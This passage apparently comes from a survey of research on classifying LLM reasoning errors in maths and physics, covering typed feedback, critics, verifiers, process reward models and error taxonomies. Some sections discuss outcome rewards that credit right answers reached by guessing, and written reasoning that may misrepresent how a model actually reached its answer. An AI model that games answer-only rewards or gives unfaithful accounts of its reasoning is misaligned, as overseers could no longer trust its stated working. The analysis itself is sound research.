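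On a set of elementary word problems, a 220-million-parameter model wrote 34.1% of equations correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 47.2% with the critic. Reinforcement learning with a single numerical reward gave 31.5%. The comparison with reinforcement learning favours the critic, because the reward measured only how closely an equation's wording matched the reference, and the critic was also available during testing. Without the critic at test time, accuracy was 39.8%, which is a little under half of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that practice with typed feedback can carry over to unaided work, which *Reason, Reward, Refine* requires.

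Paul and colleagues also replaced some of the critic's comments with random ones. Replacing up to half of them during training did no significant harm. During testing, however, bad feedback easily misled the model, which had learned to follow the critic. A perfect critic raised accuracy to 66.0%, but its advantage over the ordinary trained critic disappeared once a quarter of its comments were random.

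A year later, *Improving Physics Reasoning in Large Language Models Using Mixture of Refinement Agents* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2024) introduced the direct forerunner of the physics training system. It used the same three error types and much the same help, but did not train the model. GPT-4o looked for errors in each solution without a reference answer, and the model that wrote the solution then revised it, following the same order of priority among the types. Unlike the later system, it repeated this cycle until GPT-4o found no errors or it reached a limit, so a later round could correct a wrong diagnosis.

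Accuracy on PhysicsQA rose from 56.8% to 70.1% for Llama 3 70B and from 54.6% to 70.6% for Gemma 2 27B. The method repaired about 73% of calculation errors in both models, but only 47% of Llama's conceptual errors and 49% of Gemma's. It repaired four of Llama's six misreadings and five of Gemma's eight. (The paper's table swaps the rows for misreadings and conceptual errors, but its text fits the error counts.)

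Finding the right formula was evidently not enough to fix many conceptual errors. GPT-4o could solve 79.5% of these problems by itself, so some of the gain may have come from a stronger model identifying the wrong solutions. Neither of these earlier studies compared typed comments with equally detailed untyped ones.

### Whether naming the type helps

*Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (Daheim, Macina and colleagues, 2024) came closer to that comparison, in a tutoring setting. GPT-3.5 replied to a simulated student who had made a mistake. It received either no diagnosis, a broad category such as "careless" or "misinterpret", or a written description of the error. Teachers judged the replies from 40 conversations.

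| Diagnosis given to GPT-3.5 | Reply identifies the cause | Reply is factually correct | Reply gives a useful next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 37.5% | 30.0% |
| Category only | 27.5% | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| Written description | 57.5% | 62.5% | 45.0% |

The category helped little on its own, while the description roughly doubled the share of replies that identified the cause. The teachers often disagreed (kappas of 0.13 to 0.25), so the smaller differences mean little. The study measured the quality of the replies, not whether a student corrected the mistake.

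Naming the type of an error may help a model more if the feedback also describes the error. *Autoformalization in the Wild* (2025) had GPT-4o translate mathematical definitions into a formal language and then repair its errors. On every dataset, a method with instructions written for a particular category of error had the lowest overall error rate. But those instructions brought no such improvement unless GPT-4o also received the details of the error.

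In *MathDebugger*, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether giving a model the error type improves its corrections. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to correct faulty mathematics questions and answers, with and without the true error type, and had people judge the results. The corrections were better with the type, and the difference was statistically significant. In practice, a verifier would have to supply the type, and the best of the 14 models tested classified only about 64% of wrong answers correctly. Always choosing "logic", the most common of the three types, would have been correct 52% of the time.

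The benefit also seems to depend on the type of error. *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (2025) tested prompts that warned a model about likely errors, using 500 examples of each type. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on problems where the model had misunderstood what the question required, and rose by 3.7% where it had overlooked constraints. The gains were much larger for errors in calculation and applying formulas. This matches the physics results, where calculation errors were also the easiest to reduce.

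Specific feedback appears to help more than general feedback, whether or not it names a type. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised answers containing a fault that researchers had inserted. Compared with revising without feedback, they fixed about 3–10% more cases when told only that a problem existed, 6–17% more when told what it was, and 9–32% more when told how to fix it. Any comparison of typed and untyped feedback therefore needs to give both the same amount of detail.

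A test of feedback also needs a control group that retries without it, since some second attempts succeed by chance. *FMC* (2025), which translated competition problems into formal language, included one. Among translations that failed the formal checker, four second attempts succeeded with error messages and three without. Feedback from a different check, on whether the translation kept the original meaning, helped much more and raised overall accuracy by 10.52%.

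*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that six small models became more likely to repeat a failed tool call after seeing it with its error message. Most of the effect came from seeing the call itself. In a code repair task, however, the error message made models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty program. *Reason, Reward, Refine* also puts the first attempt in the prompt, so its feedback may partly serve to counter the model's tendency to repeat the original mistake.

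### Help that needs no diagnosis

Some of the benefit of error types may not require classifying each solution. Yoshida and colleagues turned eight common classes of error into a fixed checklist that goes into every prompt. It covers, for example, whether the model has extracted all the conditions and checked that a theorem's prerequisites hold. The checklist significantly improved accuracy, with consistent gains across three model families. It doesn't cover arithmetic, so it complements a calculator.

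A study of human students suggests the same thing. In *Towards Just-in-Time Adaptive Feedback* (2026), the error rate on a quiz question dropped below 10% when students had feedback from a language model, even though the model was poor at predicting their error types. Whatever type the model predicted, the feedback drew on expert advice about concepts that students might have missed. The study compared different semesters, so differences between the classes may also have contributed.

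The case for routing is stronger when the possible repairs are different actions. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) repairs systems that search for documents before answering. If the documents lack the necessary evidence, the system has to search again, but if they contain it, the system can keep them and redo only the reasoning. Choosing the wrong repair leads to an unnecessary search or leaves the evidence missing.

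For a short physics problem, a prompt could contain an explanation of the error, a formula and the output of a program. The most useful missing experiment would compare this combined help with help chosen by error type and with help chosen at random, using the same explanation each time. If the combined help worked as well as help chosen by type, the developer could avoid giving the wrong kind of correction, though the prompt would be longer.

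## What a list of error types leaves out

Choosing a penalty or correction by error type only works if the type gives useful information about the mistake. Labellers often disagree, but some problems would remain even if they always agreed. Two labellers can agree that a line relies on a false rule when the model went wrong three steps earlier. They can also agree that every line of a solution is true when the model only guessed the answer.

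### The visible error and its source

Suppose a solution to Ana's problem opens by restating the offer as "20% off bills over $15". It gets the price and the bill right, then multiplies 21 by 0.8 and gives $16.80. A verifier could easily accept the opening, because it closely resembles the problem's wording, and reject only the last line. It might then call the mistake conceptual, because the last line seems to rely on a false rule about discounts. But the first mistake is in the opening, where the model misread the offer, so the verifier would get both the location and the type wrong.

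Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, try to trace an error back to its source. Their method, PRO, needs no training and works by prompting a language model:

1. It checks whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and whether the step gives a valid basis for the next one.
2. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, it splits that step and the next into smaller pieces and checks them again.
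3. It lists up to five steps that could be the source, including the step where the problem became visible.
4. It rewrites each candidate, repeats both checks on the rewritten step, and uses the results to choose the likeliest source.

An ordinary step-by-step verifier judges each step using only that step and the ones before it, so it can miss an error that shows up only in later steps. The table compares PRO with such a verifier on grade-school problems from ProcessBench and on medical reasoning with planted errors. Each cell shows the verifier's result, then PRO's, in percent.

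| Model | Grade-school: first error found | Grade-school: correct solution accepted | Medical: first error found | Medical: correct solution accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.1 → 68.1 | 94.8 → 94.3 | 27.6 → 40.0 | 81.8 → 71.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 71.0 → 76.8 | 97.4 → 90.7 | 28.9 → 38.2 | 80.4 → 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.7 → 80.7 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 33.8 → 42.2 | 59.1 → 48.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.6 → 70.5 | 93.3 → 92.8 | 12.4 → 27.1 | 88.4 → 86.7 |

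PRO helps little on the grade-school problems, which have short solutions. It finds many more errors in the medical solutions, but it also rejects more correct ones with every model, so part of the gain may come from being stricter.

A test on number triangles gives better evidence for the idea behind PRO, because the size of the triangle controls how far an error can spread. On the smallest triangles, Llama scored 98.4 with PRO and 99.4 with the backward-looking method. On the largest, it scored 56.5 with PRO and 46.6 with the backward-looking method.

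The forward check seems to do harm unless something then separates the original error from its consequences. With the smaller Qwen model, PRO found 68.1% of first errors on the grade-school problems. It found 44.9% without the stage that compares candidates, and 56.3% without any of the method's three additions.

The rewriting test could also fail for the step that caused an error, because Wang and colleagues compare the rewritten step with the original next step. In the $19.00 solution, step 2 has 14 × 1.50 = 20, and step 3 takes 20% of the $5 above $15. Rewriting step 2 to give 21 makes it conflict with step 3, which still uses the $5. A stronger causal test would be to correct the suspected step, have the model redo everything after it, and check whether the later errors disappear.

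The causal test would help here, although it requires generating new continuations for every candidate. A more detailed list of error types would not help, because the verifier would still classify the wrong step.

### Mistakes that the model corrects

Models trained to reason at length often notice their own mistakes. *Beyond the First Error* has two rules for labelling the steps after a mistake. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on an earlier mistake is also labelled wrong. Under "error cessation", a step that corrects the mistake, or starts a new approach without errors, is labelled correct.

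The table applies these rules to a solution in which the model corrects its multiplication. The middle column follows the older convention of marking every step after the first error as wrong.

| Step | Older convention | *Beyond the First Error* |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One pen costs $1.50 | Right | Right |
| 2. 14 × 1.50 = 20 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3. 20% of the $5 above $15 is $1 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4. Checking again, 14 × 1.50 = 21 | Wrong | Right |
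| 5. 20% of $6 is $1.20, so Ana pays $19.80 | Wrong | Right |

Existing process reward models handled solutions badly when the language model made a mistake and later corrected it. The paper tested three of them on solutions with correct final answers. Qwen's verifier accepted 98% of solutions with no wrong steps but 88% of those with a corrected mistake. Acceptance fell from 93% to 59% for Skywork's verifier and from 79% to 27% for Math-Shepherd's. Some of the drop may come from different definitions of a correct solution, since a verifier trained to reject everything after a first error should reject these solutions.

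The team then had a reasoning model label 1.7 million samples by the two rules and trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on them. On a test of single steps, the new verifier had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for Qwen's. More than a third of the steps that Qwen's verifier accepted were wrong, compared with 15% for the new one. But the new verifier rejected about one in five correct steps, more than Qwen's did. The test labels follow the new rules, which gives the new verifier an advantage.

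The new verifier was also better at choosing among solutions to MATH500, a set of competition problems. When it picked the best of 64 attempts at each problem, 81.6% of its choices were correct, compared with 77.8% for the next best verifier. On 30 AIME problems, it and Math-Shepherd's verifier each chose eight correct solutions. The team ranked solutions by the score of their last step, which suits a verifier that doesn't penalise mistakes that are later corrected.

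A comparison with automatic labels is fairer, because both verifiers learned from the same solutions. One set of labels came from the two rules, and the other from continuing the solution from each step eight times and checking the answers. The verifier trained on labels from the rules picked a correct solution for 78.6% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 76.0% for the verifier trained on labels from continuations. Labels from continuations also depend on which model writes the continuations. Two models produced the same label for only 79% of steps, and they agreed less on longer solutions.

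None of this decides what penalty a corrected mistake should get, which depends partly on whether people will read the working.

Models correct their mistakes often enough for the choice to matter. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label 15,282 responses from 15 small models. Among the MATH-500 responses in which GPT-4o found at least one failure, reasoning models still reached the right answer in 40.8%, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. On a test of logical argument, ordinary models did so more often (24.5% against 11.1%).

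These figures overstate how often models recover from mistakes. GPT-4o's list of failures includes lucky guesses, meaning right answers from wrong reasoning, so each one counts as a recovery.

A second label could record whether the model had corrected each error by the end of the solution, which dividing computational errors into narrower types would not show. A training method could then reduce or drop the penalty for corrected errors while still recording their type.

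### Right answers from unsound reasoning

*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathOlympiadEval, a dataset for measuring how often right answers come from unsound reasoning. The dataset has 204 competition problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models trained with outcome rewards. Mathematics graduate students judged the reasoning, and each judgement went through three rounds of review. The table covers the 146 problems that ask for an answer and leaves out the 58 that ask for a proof.

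| Source of problems | Problems | Right answer | Sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 88.1% | 47.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 41.9% | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning, a training dataset | 56 | 92.9% | 53.6% |
| All | 146 | 80.1% | 39.7% |

An outcome reward would have given full marks to 117 solutions, 59 of which had unsound reasoning. The models that produced these solutions date from early 2025, and newer ones may reason better, but models still learn from rewards that check only the answer.

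The dataset sorts unsound solutions into five categories: guessing, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities, calculation errors and other logical fallacies. Other logical fallacies account for 59.8% of these solutions and guessing for 34.1%. The other three categories make up the remaining 6%, so the size of the penalty for calculation errors would hardly matter here.

Guessing doesn't fit the four types well. Suppose a model adds up the first few odd numbers, gets 1, 4, 9 and 16, and concludes that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². It has read the problem correctly, the rule is true and the arithmetic is right. One could call this a procedural error because a step is missing, but the missing step is the entire proof. Every line of a circular argument can also be true, so a verifier that only checks each line for truth can't detect that the argument assumes what it should prove.

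Guo and colleagues use this list, without calculation errors, in their verifier, ParaStepVerifier. It gives a language model one step at a time, with the problem and the rest of the solution as context, and asks it to look for each of the remaining types. The result for a step is:

V = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₘ)

Each e is 1 if the verifier finds that type of error and 0 if it doesn't, so the step passes only if every e is 0. The types have no weights, and a solution passes only if all its steps do, so one error of any of these types is enough to reject it.

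Under such a strict rule, even a low rate of false alarms can cause many correct solutions to be rejected. Solutions in the dataset have about five steps on average. If a verifier wrongly faulted 5% of good steps, independently of one another, it would reject 23% of correct five-step solutions.

The team tested the list of error types and the division into steps separately. The table gives F1 scores for detecting unsound solutions.

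| Model used as verifier | Whole solution, no list | Whole solution, with list | Step by step, no list | Step by step, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 66.7 | 57.6 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 65.2 | 68.6 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 77.1 | 71.6 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 83.4 |

Adding the list raised the score by about 10 points on average, and checking step by step raised it by about 5. This suggests that a list can help just by showing the verifier what to look for, even if the verifier then names the wrong type. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the full method scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when judging whole solutions without a list (83.3), at roughly a tenth of the cost.

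However, when most solutions are unsound, a verifier can get a high F1 score by being strict. Rejecting every solution to the 146 answer-finding problems would give an F1 of 75.2. The results don't include separate figures for precision and recall, so some of the improvement may come from rejecting more solutions, whether or not they are sound.

A finer list of error types does help with guessing, since a verifier can look for a general claim supported only by examples. A different kind of test, such as changing the numbers in a problem, can also expose a guess that relied on a pattern specific to the original numbers.

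### Errors in advanced proofs

Four error types that suit school word problems may not suit university proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* tests models on 245 undergraduate and doctoral-level proofs and sorts the failed ones into four groups of its own. The table compares these groups with the four types and gives the number of failures for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting and for a weaker model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B.

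| Group | What it includes | Nearest of the four types | GPT-5.5 | Intern-S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Misreading the problem or trying to prove the wrong thing | Comprehension, in part | 41 | 48 |
| Assumption | Unsupported premises, misapplied theorems | Conceptual | 12 | 17 |
| Reasoning | Unjustified leaps, circular arguments, false claims, miscalculations | Any except comprehension | 26 | 81 |
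| Structural | Incomplete arguments, wrong references to earlier steps | Procedural | 2 | 18 |
| Other | | | 13 | 13 |
| Total | | | 94 | 177 |

The stronger model made far fewer reasoning and structural errors than the weaker one but almost as many strategy errors, which account for 43.6% of its failures. Each failed proof has only one category, so the weaker model's other failures may also have involved bad strategies. Still, poor strategies may cause a larger share of failures as models improve, and the four types describe that mistake badly. A model can understand the problem, know the relevant theorems and carry out each step correctly, but follow a plan that doesn't lead to a proof.

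The groups have their own drawback. They put calculation errors in the same category as false claims and circular arguments, so a training method that used these groups could not penalise calculation errors less than the other two.

*AdvancedMathBench* also labels more than the first error, because a proof often contains a harmless slip before the mistake that invalidates it. Experts read the whole proof, mark each error that a small correction would fix, and separately mark the first fatal error. If a proof has a wrong sign in step 2 that affects nothing and a false lemma in step 6, a first-error label would record only the wrong sign.

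Whether a proof is missing a step also depends on the reader's level. A step that a textbook can leave out for doctoral students may be essential in a first-year exam. As a verifier, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs. It was too strict in 94 of those cases, often because it treated a conventional omission as an error. A procedural penalty therefore needs a standard for how much detail the proof should contain, which a finer list of errors would not provide.

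A model can correctly reject a proof but misdiagnose the error. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but the figure fell to 55.1% when its explanation also had to match the experts' analysis. The second figure is more relevant because a typed penalty or correction depends on that explanation.

A finer list of error types would help separate misreadings from bad plans, and miscalculations from bad logic, in this kind of mathematics. Deciding which errors matter also requires a severity label.

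### Lists built from observed errors

Instead of choosing types in advance, researchers can collect mistakes and build a list from them. Sanders, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, do this separately for each subject:

1. A model attempts a set of problems, and the researchers keep the attempts with wrong answers.
2. Another language model reduces each attempt to the steps that led to its answer, which removes abandoned ideas.
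3. It compares this summary with the correct solution and writes down what may have gone wrong. Each entry has a short description, instructions for recognising the error and a keyword.
4. It merges related keywords, which usually halves their number.

The result is a list of about 250 errors for each subject. To check a new solution, a judge model first picks the keywords that apply, then looks only for the errors filed under them. A solution with any listed error counts as wrong, as in ParaStepVerifier.

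The team tested these lists on mathematics, software and chemical engineering. The lists raised the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdicts by up to 11.6%. Most of the improvement came from the model catching more wrong solutions, though it also rejected more correct ones.

They also used the verdicts as rewards for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first two results are the share of problems solved, and the last is the share of software fixes that ran without an error, whether or not they were correct.

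| Reward | Mathematics | Software | Software fixes that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 5.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge without a list | 10.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Judge with the derived list | 15.2% | 2.5% | 20.0% |
| Checking the final answer | 16.1% | Not tested | Not tested |

In mathematics, giving the judge the list worked almost as well as checking answers. This is useful because building the list required only 200 wrong solutions, while checking answers required a reference answer for each of 1,400 training problems. The software result is much weaker, since 2.5% is two problems out of 80. Each score is the model's best during training, and the reward worked best with a penalty for very short solutions. The list may therefore not explain the whole gain.

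*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) builds a list that is easier to compare with the four types. Its jury is a group of language models that independently look for defects in a solution, then either debate their findings or pass them to one model to consolidate. To derive the list, the team ran such a jury on three models' solutions to the 2026 AIME problems. A language model then read the defects in batches, keeping every existing category and adding a new one only when a defect fitted nowhere else. A final pass merged near-duplicates and left eight groups with 56 subtypes.

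The team used this list to classify 3,384 defects in 1,920 solutions by another model, Nemotron 3 Super.

| Group | Defects | Nearest of the four types |
|---|---|---|
| Self-monitoring and error handling | 1,132 | None |
| Logical reasoning | 554 | Mostly conceptual |
| Computation and algebra | 476 | Mostly computational |
| Proof method and rigour | 406 | Procedural, in part |
| Output failures | 382 | None |
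| Counting and structure | 228 | Conceptual or procedural |
| Reading the problem | 113 | Comprehension |
| Geometry | 93 | Conceptual or computational |

About 45% of the defects belong to the two groups with no counterpart among the four types. This figure overstates the gap, because 927 of those defects are cases in which the model kept reasoning from a false premise. That category describes what followed a mistake, which could itself have been a misreading, a wrong formula or a slip. Without those cases, the two groups hold about 17% of all defects, including solutions that break off before the end, good approaches that the model abandoned, and contradictions that it flagged but did not resolve. A list of four types needs at least one extra category for these.

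Most of the 56 subtypes add little. The ten most common account for about two-thirds of the defects. Two never occurred, and another 13 occurred fewer than ten times each, which is too few to set a separate penalty or test whether it works.

Adding more categories doesn't guarantee that they divide errors usefully. The computation group includes 103 wrong formulas, identities or substitutions, so a smaller penalty for the whole group would also apply to these errors, which a calculator can't fix.

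People can learn the four types quickly, each one occurs often enough to study, and most suggest a particular correction. A derived list covers more, but it depends on the problems and models that produced it. Guessing makes up about a third of the unsound solutions in MathOlympiadEval but less than 1% of the defects in the AIME solutions. Although the two datasets count errors differently, a list built from one would probably describe the other poorly. Wang and colleagues warn that they have not validated their list and that a second run could produce different categories.

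The best tests of the jury measure how well it locates defects, not how well it identifies their type. On Hard2Verify, a test with difficult mathematics, three copies of an open-weight model scored 82.3 after debating, while no copy scored above 69.3 alone. Pooling their separate findings without debate gave 80.2, so most of the gain came from having several readers. A single pass by Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and cost more than six times as much as the debate.

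The jury also rates severity unusually, by what a model would learn from the error. A false rule that could carry over to other problems is fatal, while a single arithmetic mistake or misread number is at most major. This gives a reason to penalise slips less that doesn't depend on calculators. But the jury applies the definition inconsistently. In one of the paper's examples, it rates a solution as fatal because the text breaks off before the answer, even though an incomplete solution teaches no false rule.

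Another experiment tested whether the jury's descriptions help a model correct itself. Nemotron retried 877 solutions in which the jury had found a defect. It got 71.2% right when told only which steps were defective, and 76.2% when also given a diagnosis and a severity rating. The feedback did not name a category, so this result supports describing errors in detail but gives no evidence that a long list of error types helps.

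None of these experiments compared a derived list with four fixed types. A reasonable compromise would be to use the long list to find errors and group its entries into a few types for penalties. The grouping should depend on how the training method treats each error, so wrong formulas and wrong sums should remain separate types even if both involve algebra.

### What the written reasoning can't show

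All these lists classify the text a model writes. Nyandwi and colleagues caution that written reasoning can be incomplete, come after the model has already settled on an answer, or misrepresent the model's internal computation.

Suppose a model has memorised the answer to Ana's problem, $19.80, from its training data. It still writes out some steps, including "14 × 1.50 = 20", and ends with the memorised number. That line is a computational error, but it had no effect on the answer. Penalising it might change the steps the model writes without changing how it gets its answers.

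One label in the study is meant for reasoning that a model seems to have worked out backwards from its answer. GPT-4o assigned this label by reading the response, so it could only catch cases in which the text showed signs of working backwards.

In a manual check of 720 decisions about six kinds of reasoning behaviour, people agreed with GPT-4o 95.1% of the time. This agreement shows that the behaviours are easy to recognise in the text, but it doesn't show what happened inside the model.

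Labels can also reflect information given to the judge. One behaviour was "confidence calibration", meaning that the model sounds as certain as its reasoning justifies. Responses from language-only models were right 99.6% of the time when GPT-4o labelled this behaviour as present and 20.0% when it didn't. But GPT-4o was given the correct answer while labelling, so it may have based the label partly on whether the response was right.

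The study also shows that a visible sign of careful reasoning can become common without being very useful. Reasoning models expressed uncertainty in 25–85% of their responses, depending on the benchmark, compared with 4–28% for ordinary models. Language-only models were right 13.9 points less often when they expressed uncertainty. Much of this difference probably arises because models express uncertainty more often on hard problems, since it almost disappeared when the researchers compared a reasoning model's attempts at the same question. Even so, rewarding expressions of doubt could easily make them more frequent without improving the answers.

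A more detailed list would have the same limit, because it would still classify the same text. Simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted several of GPT-4o's labels better than chance. The labels therefore correspond to something in the model, but that could just be whatever leads it to write in a certain way.

A more direct test is to change a step and have the model continue from there. For example, a researcher could replace 21 with 20 in step 2 of a correct solution to Ana's problem. If the answer changes to $19.00, the later steps depend on that line. If it stays at $19.80, the model may have ignored the line, or noticed the error and corrected it without saying so. Telling these apart would take many altered versions, including some whose changes the model could not detect as mistakes, such as a different price for the pens in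 both the problem and the solution.
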